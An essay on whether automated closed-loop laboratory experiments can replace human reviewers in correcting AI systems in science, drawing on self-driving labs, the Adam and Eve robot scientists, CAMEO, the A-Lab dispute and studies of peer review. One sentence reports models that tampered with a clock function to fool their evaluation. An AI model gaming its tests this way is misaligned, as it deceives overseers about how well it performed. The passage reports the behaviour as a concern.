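# Can automated experiments replace human review as a correction signal for AI?

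## What it means for an experiment to correct an AI

In a closed-loop laboratory, software picks each experiment, machines run it, and the result is used to choose the next one. Most of the literature calls this a self-driving laboratory. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, list its usual parts as automated instruments, an AI component that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the work and manages the data. According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a self-driving laboratory differs from a robotic one, which repeats predefined operations, because it uses its observations to select later experiments. The approach descends from the "robot scientists" of the 2000s, and researchers now apply it to carbon nanotubes, thin films,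 batteries and chemical reactions.

The AI component may be an optimiser, which picks the next experiment to raise a score, or an agent, which chooses and carries out its own next steps and is usually built on a language model. Either can be wrong about the material it works on. Scientists have long dealt with such errors in their own work by running another experiment or having a colleague look for the mistake. Closed-loop laboratories run plenty of experiments but provide much less review by colleagues. Some researchers hold that the experiments suffice, others that human reviewers must stay, and others would divide the checking between machines and people.

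A correction signal is information from outside an AI system that shows the system where it is wrong and can change what it does next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly uses "verifiable" for success that people can check by evidence outside the model's own narrative. A laboratory balance or a sceptical chemist can supply such evidence, but an agent's written assurance that the run went well cannot. Human review means that a qualified person checks a plan, a measurement, an interpretation or a published claim and has the power to reject it.

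### One turn of the loop

A robot that mixes food colouring shows the whole loop on a small scale. Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, turned a 3D printer into a liquid handler for US$1,400 and set an optimiser to match target colours with red, yellow and blue colourant and water. Each recipe has ten units of 100 µL, with at most five units of any one liquid, which leaves 146 possible recipes. For a grass green target the optimiser had 24 trials. (A commercial robot did the pipetting in that campaign, because the converted printer works at a quarter of its speed. The camera and the software were the same.)

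A turn begins with a belief, meaning a statistical model of how the score depends on the recipe. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) calls this model the current "state of belief" about the system. The model's assumptions can be wrong before the first experiment. For example, the colour model needs a figure for measurement noise. The researchers used 0.3 units of colour difference, based on ten preparations of the target, but the colour produced by the same recipe later shifted by more than ten times that amount.

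The optimiser then picks a recipe, usually by Bayesian optimisation, which Lee and colleagues describe as the most widely adopted method for the job. It combines a surrogate model with an acquisition function. The surrogate model is typically a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over all the curves that could link conditions to scores. For any untried condition *x*, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation, which is small near tested conditions and large far from them. The acquisition function uses those two numbers to rank candidates, balancing a high predicted score against the chance to learn more. A common choice is expected improvement, which Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, define as the average of max(0, *f*(*x*) − *y*_best), where *f*(*x*) is the unknown response and *y*_best is the best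 score so far. If the best score is 10, a candidate with a predicted score of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of about 0.4. A candidate with a predicted score of only 8 but a standard deviation of 5 has about 1.15, so the optimiser tries that one, because its wide uncertainty leaves room for a large gain. The method can choose only within its hypothesis space, the set of explanations or candidates that a system is able to consider, so if the best green needs a fourth dye, none of the 146 recipes will contain that dye.

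Machines now run the experiment, but Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* that people still load most of the equipment, and that a plate in the wrong slot or the wrong rack of pipette tips can spoil a run before the robot moves. Pipetting can also go wrong. When Ayeche and colleagues weighed the liquid their converted printer dispensed, one dispense on the second day produced nothing and another came up short, so they had to repeat both.

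An instrument returns a readout, the raw number or pattern before it is interpreted. In the colour loop, a smartphone camera takes ten readings of red, green and blue from each well, and reflections or a shift in the camera's aim can distort them. Software then interprets the readout, in this case by converting the camera values into standard colour coordinates, assuming the light resembles average daylight.

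Interpretation is harder in chemistry. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that ran reactions overnight. One of its first results was a yield of exactly zero, which the analysis software had marked as passing. Either the reaction had made no product or the software had missed the product's peak. Every run with a passing analysis and a finite yield went into the campaign's model. Because zero is finite, a missed peak could have gone in as a failed reaction.

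The software uses the interpreted readout to compute a score, which the optimiser tries to improve. The colour score is a standard measure of the difference between two colours, and is zero when they are identical. A score can be a poor measure of what people want. This one measures how close a colour is to a target when photographed with one phone camera, and Ayeche and colleagues warn that such values cannot show that a colour meets any industrial specification.

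In the last step, the system adds the new result to its data and updates its belief. This can go wrong if an accurate measurement is linked to the wrong sample. *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery* (2026) tested this by deliberately relinking records in archived experiments. The surrogate model fitted the false pairings, and the loop proposed further experiments based on them. The paper reports no known case of this in a working closed-loop laboratory.

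The grass green campaign did improve. The best of the six starting recipes, all of which contained red, missed the target by 43.0 units, and by trial 18 the optimiser had found a recipe without red that missed by 1.6. None of the 24 trials met the tolerance of 1.1. At trial 12, the optimiser had happened to pick the recipe the researchers had used to make the target, and it missed by 3.6. The trial 18 recipe, which had one more unit of blue and one fewer of water, therefore scored better than the target's own recipe.

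The optimiser handled 3.6 like any other score. The published algorithm has no step that compares trial 12 with the original preparation, and it never repeats a recipe it has already measured. The researchers knew what the recipe in trial 12 should look like, so for them the trial worked as a control, a sample whose correct result is known in advance. They could tell from it that something had changed between calibration and campaign, but their data could not show whether the cause was a change in the liquid, a change in the light or the passage of time.

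The standard mathematics helps explain why the optimiser could not learn the same lesson. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write each result as *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise that averages zero. An error that shifts every reading the same way does not average zero, so the model includes it in *f*, as if it were a property of the material. Replicates, which are repeats of the same experiment, reduce the random error but not the constant shift. A correction signal for that shift has to come from a control or a different kind of measurement.

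### Commanded, realised and observed conditions

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these errors to confusion between commanded conditions (what the software ordered), realised conditions (what physically happened to the sample) and observed conditions (what the instrument recorded).

They illustrate the gap with an invented dispenser. The software always orders 200 µL, but the dispenser delivers 200 µL half the time and 188 µL the other half, and the response appears only at the full volume. A model that learns only from the orders will estimate a 50% chance of a response. That forecast is correct for this dispenser but misdescribes the chemistry, which is perfectly regular in the example. The forecast will fail on a dispenser with a different pattern of errors, and more runs on the first one will only make the model more certain of its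 estimate. Weighing each dispense solves the problem because the weights show that the variation comes from the delivery rather than the reaction.

According to *Optimization of liquid handling parameters for viscous liquid transfers with pipetting robots* (2024), automated air-displacement pipettes fail to accurately transfer liquids with a viscosity above 100 centipoise, about a hundred times that of water. Repeatedly weighing the liquid and using an optimiser to adjust the suction and release speeds brought the error within 5% for liquids up to 1,275 centipoise.

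Observed conditions can drift while realised ones stay the same. Ayeche and colleagues filled sets of ten wells, each set from a single batch of colour, and photographed them. In the evening photographs, wells in the same set differed from one another by 2.8 to 3.6 units on average. In morning daylight, the average difference for blue and orange rose to between 4.2 and 5.0. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats such variation as normal in laboratories, where instruments drift and reagents vary between lots.

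For Xu and colleagues, the record must therefore hold the realised condition or the best available measurement of it. Otherwise, the belief changes according to what the software ordered. Dashboards can also show commands in place of actual conditions. The on-screen twin of the colour robot mirrors the commands sent to it, so the robot's builders added a webcam that records where the carriage really is.

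### Three closures

Xu and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "closing the loop". Operational closure means that the laboratory ran the experiment it intended to. Epistemic closure means that the result changed a belief or the choice of the next experiment. Evidential closure means that the record supports the claim about the world that someone draws from it, such as "this material is new".

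The grass green campaign had epistemic closure, because results steered the choice of recipes and the search moved away from red. Its operational closure is uncertain, since nobody could tell whether the true recipe missed the target because the mixture had changed or because the camera had. Whether it had evidential closure depends on the claim. The record supports the claim that this mixture came closest to the stored target on that day's camera, but not the claim that this recipe makes the best grass green. For the second claim, Ayeche and colleagues would want fresh preparations in random positions and a comparison with a calibrated instrument.

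A single score hides these differences. Xu and colleagues argue that badly chosen and badly executed experiments both lower the score, so it cannot show which part of the laboratory needs repair. They recommend that laboratories count attempted trials, valid observations, candidate claims and independently confirmed findings separately, and distinguish valid negative results from failed executions. These distinctions affect what "correct" means, because an optimiser can respond to every result while the claim at the end of the campaign remains untested.

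### Where people review, and what "replace" would mean

People can step in at five points, and replacing them means something different at each. One replacement below is an orthogonal measurement, which measures the same thing a second time using a different physical principle, so the two measurements are unlikely to fail in the same way.

| Point of review | What a person can reject | What would have to replace the person |
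|---|---|---|
| Goal | An unsafe or worthless objective, or a score that misses the point of it | Results that can change the objective itself |
| Plan | A dangerous, wasteful or uninformative experiment | Fixed limits and automatic checks that block it |
| Measurement | A readout from a faulty instrument or a spoiled sample | Controls, replicates and orthogonal measurements that decide which readouts count |
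| Interpretation | A wrong account of what a readout means | A further measurement on which the rival accounts disagree |
| Published claim | A statement that the record does not support | A fresh test with a pass mark set in advance |

A laboratory can drop one kind of review and keep another, and a single autonomy grade doesn't show which kind it kept. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks systems from 0 to 5 by the degree of human intervention. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) reserves level 3 for agents that design and run a physical experiment without required human approval in ordinary operation. That definition doesn't specify who checks the claim afterwards. Xu and colleagues prefer to ask who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles execution and recovery, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

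People still set the goal in nearly all of this work. Xu and colleagues treat the objective as an input from a person or institution and leave it off their list of decisions that a workflow can delegate. Yu and colleagues' procedure starts with someone defining the objective, the constraints and the range of allowed designs. In the colour loop, a poor score shows that a recipe missed the target, but nothing in the loop could show that grass green was the wrong target.

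Review of the plan has loosened more. In the colour robot's first camera run, an operator approved every trial beforehand. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system for screening oxidants, the reagents that drive an oxidation, in which a researcher approves the campaign and its limits rather than each measurement. The agent then orders individual measurements within those limits, but it cannot change them or access the instrument directly. The agent also interpreted the results and flagged failed sample transfers. A separate calculation from the instrument's peaks ranked the oxidants in the same order. This checks the agent's reading of the data, but it would not reveal a fault in the samples, because both readings came from the same ones.

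At the measurement stage, software often flags a possible problem, but a person still has to respond. The checker that Qiu and colleagues built compares a webcam image of the robot's deck with the layout that the protocol requires. It cannot stop a run, so the operator has to notice the warning, and the warning may be wrong. In 15 of 29 images of a correctly loaded deck, the software mistook one aluminium block for another of similar shape. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* has a supervisor program that halts the campaign after five zero-yield or no-peak results in a row, but the agent worked through the suspicious zero by talking with its operator.

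The last stage is review of the published claim, which is where the argument over the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, took place. A laboratory can remove human reviewers at this stage without replacing them with an experiment. The AI Scientist, for example, is a 2024 system that carries a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey that distinguishes automating research tasks from automating scientific judgment, lists it as having automated review by a language model. The language model may catch errors in the text, but unless someone repeats the work or measures something new, its review can draw only on the record that the first system produced.

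## The case for letting experiments do the correcting

The argument for relying on experiments starts with their independence from the agent. A balance shows the same weight whether the agent was confident or unsure, and a persuasive write-up doesn't change how well a powder conducts electricity. Human reviewers are less independent because they usually read the agent's own account of its work and learned their field from much the same papers the model was trained on. They may therefore share the model's mistakes, which a measurement can contradict.

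Supporters can point to mathematics and computing. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, the clearest successes of language models in research come from systems that pair the model with an automatic checker. FunSearch, for example, has produced new mathematics by having a language model write programs and a separate evaluator run them to decide which ones to keep. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however plausible the argument sounds. Models are worse at checking their own work. The developers of ChemCrow, a language-model agent with chemistry tools, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded itself. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, similarly conclude that agents are most efficient where someone can check the result against a criterion set in advance. Chemistry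 and biology have no proof assistant, so supporters would use experiments to check the results.

Experiments also scale better than reading. Ross King, the computer scientist who led the work on the first robot scientists, said in 2009 that for some scientific problems "there are not enough people available to solve them", as Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* reported. Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories, ran more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures in two months for a project with OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each mixture would need about three years of full-time work. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, which sells access to such laboratories from $39 a run, said that AI models "are not going to cut it"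 without laboratories to validate what they propose.

### Experiments as a training signal

In the closed-loop laboratories described so far, a result changes a statistical model or the choice of the next experiment. Periodic Labs, which launched in 2025 with Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk among its founders, wants results to change the language model itself. In its launch text, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company argues that intelligence is "necessary, but not sufficient" because an idea becomes knowledge only when it is found to agree with reality. eWeek's *AI Scientists Just Got $300M and a Robot Army* quotes the company as saying, "Unless you have an experiment in the loop, we're just thinking." The company wants its laboratories to supply data that exist nowhere else, including the negative results that researchers seldom publish.

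*Periodic Labs*, by Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, compares Periodic's plan with the training of ChatGPT. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The score came from a reward function fitted to people's preferences between pairs of answers, so an answer can score well because people like it, even if it is false. Periodic instead proposes "a physical reward function" in which "the ground truth is the experiment". The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* attributes the same approach to Radical AI, which has a US Air Force contract to develop alloys for hypersonic aircraft.

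The boldest claim comes from a16z, a Periodic investor, which writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that once you have predicted a material's properties and made the material, "you know definitively whether you were right". That is too strong, because the robot that mixed food colouring made its target recipe and still got a poor score. A reward computed from that readout would have taught a model the wrong lesson. The statements by Periodic and its backers also describe what the company intends to build, so they are not evidence that the training works.

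Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously, in *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, for rewarding a system when it finds useful new materials that pass validation. They worry about models that cheat on tests, and mention some that tampered with a clock function to fool the evaluation. They argue that rewarding validated discoveries is enough, in principle, to shape every stage of the system, including the choice of data for the language model's initial training. The approach then depends heavily on who or what validates the materials, and their own design keeps people monitoring the experiments.

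### Adam and Eve

King's robots provide older and firmer evidence. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the first, which studied the pathway that baker's yeast uses to make certain amino acids. Each test used a strain that lacked one gene. Without that gene, the yeast may be unable to make a nutrient it needs, so the substances that restore its growth show which step the gene controls. The software chose experiments about as well as people did. Its choices cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random.

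King said at the time that there was "no human intellectual input" in designing the experiments or interpreting the data, although he told Process Engineering (*Robot baker*, 2004) that the problems were relatively simple. The answers were also already known, so the researchers could check the machine's work against them. The *Supporting Online Material* that King's team later published calls the task "rediscovery".

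In 2009 the team reported on Adam, a fully automated successor, which worked on questions whose answers were not yet known. Biochemists knew that yeast carries out certain reactions but had not identified the genes for the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed 20 hypotheses, each pairing a gene with one of 13 enzymes. To test a hypothesis, it grew a strain without the gene alongside normal yeast, added chemicals related to the reaction, and checked whether the two strains responded differently. The researchers counted 12 of the 20 hypotheses as both new and confirmed.

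The other eight hypotheses are more informative about correction. Six already had strong support in the scientific literature, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete, so they served as accidental controls. Adam's growth tests supported five of them, but the result for the sixth was not statistically significant. Neither was the result for a seventh hypothesis, which had no earlier support. The eighth had some of the strongest growth evidence of all 20, but the gene had a known function that could explain the same growth pattern, so the researchers listed it as a possible error. Repeating the growth test would not have exposed the problem, because the difference in growth was real. People found it by checking what biologists already knew about the gene.

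People also carried out the most direct confirmation. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme that helps to make lysine. The researchers purified the protein that each gene produces and measured its activity in a test tube, and all three did what Adam had predicted. This evidence was independent because it did not rely on growth. According to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, biologists had also helped to build the model of yeast metabolism from which Adam reasoned, and had designed the basic format of its experiments.

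King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) engineered yeast strains that depend on an enzyme called DHFR from malaria parasites, and another strain that depends on the human version. A promising compound slows the strains with the parasite enzyme but not the one with the human enzyme, which suggests that it isn't poisonous to all cells. Eve screened each compound, then retested the hits at several doses, with replicates, to remove false positives.

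One hit was TNP-470, a compound previously investigated as a cancer drug. Eve's results suggested that it blocks the DHFR of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The researchers then tested the compound directly on the parasite and human enzymes. Halving the human enzyme's activity took more than 1,000 times the concentration required to halve the parasite enzyme's activity. This confirmed that the compound blocks the parasite's enzyme, but it didn't show that the compound would cure a patient, and Williams and colleagues describe the yeast strains as only a model of parasites living in a human host.

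Eve can also learn from its results which compounds to test next. When the team replayed recorded screening data, this learning made it cheapest to stop after testing a third to a half of the library. But Eve found TNP-470 by working through a library of about 1,600 approved drugs and retesting the hits. The discovery is therefore better evidence for large-scale testing than for an AI that revises its ideas.

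### The Chalmers yeast study

A better test of whether a machine can revise its ideas came in 2026, when researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined Eve with language models and automated reasoning. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A logic program searched these for patterns, such as mutants that all tolerate lithium poorly, and a statistical model linked the patterns to levels of amino acids in the cells. This gave 1,933 hypotheses. The most common kind was that a higher or lower level of an amino acid would make yeast more or less resistant to some chemical stress. Agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, turned selected hypotheses into experiments for the robots.

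Each experiment included two checks. Software chose a control, a second amino acid that the statistical model did not link to the stress. A mass spectrometer then measured whether the added amino acid had built up inside the cells, since putting it in the liquid did not guarantee that.

Across the study's nine hypotheses, resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases, changed in the opposite direction in three, and showed no clear change in three. Only the prediction about arginine and caffeine held at every step. Arginine built up in the cells and made caffeine more harmful to them, and it did so more strongly than the control.

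One of the failed predictions led to a new finding. The system had predicted that glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but adding glutamate made yeast more resistant. Alanine, the control, protected the yeast far more than glutamate did, and glutamate had not clearly built up in the cells, so the data supported little of the original explanation. A statistical analysis of the same data then ranked other substances in the cells by how well they predicted resistance. Aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. In a new experiment, it partly protected yeast from formic acid, which the researchers describe as a first demonstration of that effect.

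The effect was modest: growth rose 7% for each added millimole per litre, and aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast on their own. According to the study's summary of results, the amount of aminoadipate inside the cells also changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adding aminoadipate helps, but not the proposed reason. The same automated platform produced both the earlier data and the confirmation, whereas a separate manual test confirmed Adam's lysine genes.

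Testing the ninth hypothesis required no new experiment. The hypothesis predicted that proline would lower resistance to formic acid, but the software found in its own records that proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate test and had no such effect there. A laboratory that stores every result, including the failures, can reject some ideas with almost no extra work.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits. In this study, people still prepared stock solutions, carried some plates between machines and reviewed each plan for safety. In *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter*, Chalmers' announcement of 30 September 2026, King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova said that such laboratories are meant to take over the more routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments,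 not to replace researchers today. King added that people remain important for setting priorities, interpreting the wider context and upholding ethical rules. He is thus arguing for automating the planning, the measurement and the narrow interpretation of results, with people still setting the goal.

### CAMEO

The materials system CAMEO chose its own X-ray measurements at a synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-ray beams. In *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) used it to look for a material for optical memory, which stores information by switching between a disordered and a crystalline state. The two states should differ optically as much as possible, so the team scored each material by the difference between the states' optical bandgaps, the minimum energy of light that each state absorbs.

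The team had already deposited 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium on a wafer. CAMEO first mapped which crystal structures occurred in which mixtures. It then searched the most promising region of that map, guided by the fact that properties often change sharply where one structure changes to another. At each step, the system directed the X-ray beam and a human expert calculated the score from the raw optical data. After 19 rounds and about ten hours, CAMEO had found a mixture with a difference of 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for a standard memory material. Measuring all 177 mixtures would take more than 90 hours.

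The researchers then measured all of them, and CAMEO's choice was the best on the wafer. Electron microscopy showed that the material consists of two interlocking crystal structures, which offered an explanation for its unusual optical properties. The improvement appeared again on other wafers. The team also built memory devices from the material, which lasted at least 30,000 switching cycles and had up to 50% more distinct levels than devices made from the standard material. All of these checks were experiments, but people chose which ones to run.

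The team also used the complete data to test the search method itself. In 100 simulated runs from random starting points, CAMEO came within 1% of the best score in its first 20 measurements 31% of the time. The best standard method did so 10% of the time. Even so, most of CAMEO's runs would have taken longer than the one at the synchrotron.

Supporters of experimental correction can fairly call CAMEO their best-documented case. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined nine closed-loop systems, in a sample drawn mainly from computing research, and found that only CAMEO, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check operating inside the loop.

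### The objection that the answers were known in advance

In each case, people had narrowed the question and largely fixed the possible answers before the first experiment. CAMEO could choose only from the mixtures on its wafer, and Eve only from the compounds in its library. Adam's hypotheses came from a model and databases that people had compiled. A critic can accept every result and still say that the experiments were only used to pick items from a list, which is much easier than correcting an AI that invents its own theories.

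King's team answered a version of this objection in 2009. Ada Lovelace had argued in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. By that reasoning, Adam's discoveries were already implicit in the way its makers set up the problem. The team accepted that the discoveries were modest but denied that they were trivial, since the genes for the lysine enzyme had puzzled biologists for about 50 years. The reply is fair, because writing down twenty candidates does not tell anyone which of them are right.

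Supporters also reply that the lists can grow. Kusne and colleagues say that CAMEO's fixed pool of samples was due to their equipment and that the method itself has no such limit. Brunnsåker and colleagues expect their system to handle other types of hypothesis. GPT-4o struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes mistook the direction of an effect, so they suggest trying newer models. Their aminoadipate result gives this reply some support. The original 1,933 hypotheses covered only 16 of the amino acids that make up proteins, and aminoadipate is not one of them, so the data led the system to a candidate outside its first list. The new hypothesis still had the same form as the old ones, in which one substance changes resistance to one stress.

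A harder problem for the position is that an experiment can often serve as a check only because its question is narrow. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment in biology is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is difficult both to produce and to verify. Her team therefore chose a protein that glows green for its project with Ginkgo, since it gives a quick and clear signal. Unlike a proof assistant, which can check any theorem written in its language, a laboratory needs a new test for each kind of question. Each of Eve's yeast tests took about one month of a person's work and $15,000 to engineer. Williams and colleagues considered that cheap, and argued that existing technology could automate the engineering too.

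## The case for keeping human reviewers

Someone also has to decide what result would count as passing each new laboratory test. Defenders of human review want an expert to make that decision and to judge each result before anyone builds on it, but they don't object to robots doing the experiments. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept AI systems as "co-scientists" if people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments or interpreting the results. They exempt mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof within seconds. In materials science, a synthesis attempt can take months, and somebody must then interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence.

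### Rival explanations

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixed and heated powders and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Software then compared each pattern of peaks with the one expected from the target material. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, consider this kind of test inadequate because it checks only for a match with the target. Suppose a chemist heats the elements X, Y and Z together to make a new compound, XYZ. The crucible may instead contain the known compounds XY, XZ and YZ, another known combination of all three elements, some unreacted powder or a contaminant. The pattern supports the claim of a new material only if XYZ explains it better than these alternatives do.

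By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the new material is present by the probability of the pattern if it is present, divided by the probability of the pattern if a known material is present instead. If those probabilities are 95% and 90%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.06, however good the match looks. If the second probability is just 5%, they rise by a factor of 19. The software's comparison provides only the first probability.

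Some rival structures are hard to tell apart even for a chemist who looks for them. In many predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate, regular positions, while a known related crystal has the same metals distributed at random over those positions. Metals with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions can give almost identical patterns. The chemist then needs a different kind of measurement to distinguish them.

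Leeman and colleagues also distrust the single number that software uses to summarise how well a model fits the data. A peak that the model fails to explain may mean that the whole model is wrong, yet it can worsen that number no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does. The importance of a small peak depends on the question. Its absence can refute a claim that two metals are ordered, whereas a peak of the same size from a minor impurity may only require a small change to the recipe. An expert reads the pattern with the question in mind, and by doing so Leeman and colleagues found significant problems with 42 of the 43 materials that the A-Lab had reported.

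This argument shows that the rivals must be tested, but not that a person must test them. Leeman and colleagues say that automated systems will need to read a pattern the way an expert does, and they call for a reliable AI tool to do this. A program could already search the main database of inorganic crystals, which has about 200,000 entries, for known compounds that fit. It would miss some, because many known compounds, especially disordered ones, are not in the database.

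### Knowledge that papers leave out

Experts also know things that nobody has written down. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which would carry lithium ions through a battery without any liquid. People who make these materials learn which recipes tend to leave an unwanted second material in the product, and which published conductivity figures reflect the shape of the sample rather than the substance. They also hear which candidates several groups tried and dropped without publishing. The papers used to train a language model contain only the tidy results. Interpreting even a good measurement requires this background, because an electrolyte's electrical response combines conduction through the crystal grains, resistance at the boundaries between grains and effects at the electrode contacts, and the instrument does not show which is which.

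Practical knowledge can help prevent mistakes like one described in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026). An agent that needed to find families of related genes grouped them by the first letters of their names. It put every gene whose name began with CD into one family, which made no biological sense and compromised that round's conclusion. The code ran without trouble, and the error was found only in a later audit.

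Some people who build closed-loop experiments share this view. Yongtao Liu automates microscopes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his software looks for unusual behaviour in materials. In the laboratory's *AI helps Yongtao Liu build self-driving lab experiments*, he says the most common false novelty is measurement noise or an experimental artefact. He wants students to run the measurements by hand before they rely on AI, so that they can recognise these errors.

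Part of this advantage may not last. Bisht and colleagues cite work from 2016 in which a model learned from a laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses and then beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. They use the case to show how much the literature lacks, but it also shows that models can learn about failures once a laboratory records them. Closed-loop laboratories can record every failure automatically. People's ability to see that a curve has the wrong shape, even when they can't say why, is harder to put into a database.

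### When the goal should change

In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted rules of crystallography did not allow for any periodic crystal. The pattern came from a new kind of order, the quasi-periodic crystal, and Shechtman received a Nobel prize for the discovery 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the pattern.

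Bisht and colleagues expect a similar loss wherever a system pursues a fixed score. If the score rewards agreement between simulation and experiment, a material that performs much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation scores badly, and the system moves on to other materials. A scientist might ask what the simulation had left out, such as resistance at the grain boundaries, and add it. The scientist might also decide that conductivity was no longer the property to pursue. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that current agents seldom revise their beliefs in this way.

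Shechtman's story complicates the case for human review, however, because his colleagues were hostile to the finding for several years, and a panel with the power to reject it might well have done so. The story supports letting a curious person follow an anomaly, which is different from requiring experts to approve each result.

Bisht and colleagues also worry about how problems are chosen. They warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. An AI system can propose electrolytes with high conductivity, but people decide to pursue conductivity instead of ease of manufacture or stability against the electrodes. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank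 by 4.6%. But those scientists were choosing their own problems, so leaving the goal to people will not correct this bias if the available tools have already shaped what people want to study.

### How many errors reviewers find

Bisht and colleagues anticipate the objection that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. They answer that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, including its safeguards of peer review, replication, criticism and reputational damage. Researchers have measured how well some of these safeguards work.

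In the largest trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Reviewers most often detected a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

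The trial mainly tested whether training would help reviewers. Some attended a course, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. The effects were small. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later pooled ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Reviewers can also miss a gap between the data and the claim. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an experiment in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions. Checking whether evidence supports a conclusion is the job that defenders of human review most want people to keep.

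These are medical papers, and a chemist reading a diffraction pattern may do better. AI systems have not yet been given the same test. The closest comparison is *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), in which Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. Together the systems found 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

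### Whether reviewers agree

Reviewers who apply the same standard should reach similar decisions about the same paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has tested twice whether they do. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in 2014 the organisers had two separate committees judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees.

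In 2021 the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Most submissions are rejected, so most of the agreement was on rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, much as in 2014.

Such disagreement does not prove that reviewers overlook errors. A committee may reject a sound paper because it finds the result dull, and many of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded disagreements over papers that the committees themselves had marked as borderline, the rate fell from 23% to 16%. But the committees also disagreed about correctness. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, judging that each had a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees could not agree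 whether a flaw was fatal.

### People checking AI-produced science

In the newest study, Queen and colleagues tested reviewers on a paper written from a run of their DiscoveryAgent, which analyses existing data and does no laboratory work. The paper was about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They inserted statements that misrepresented the code or the logs, then gave eight people an hour each to find the errors.

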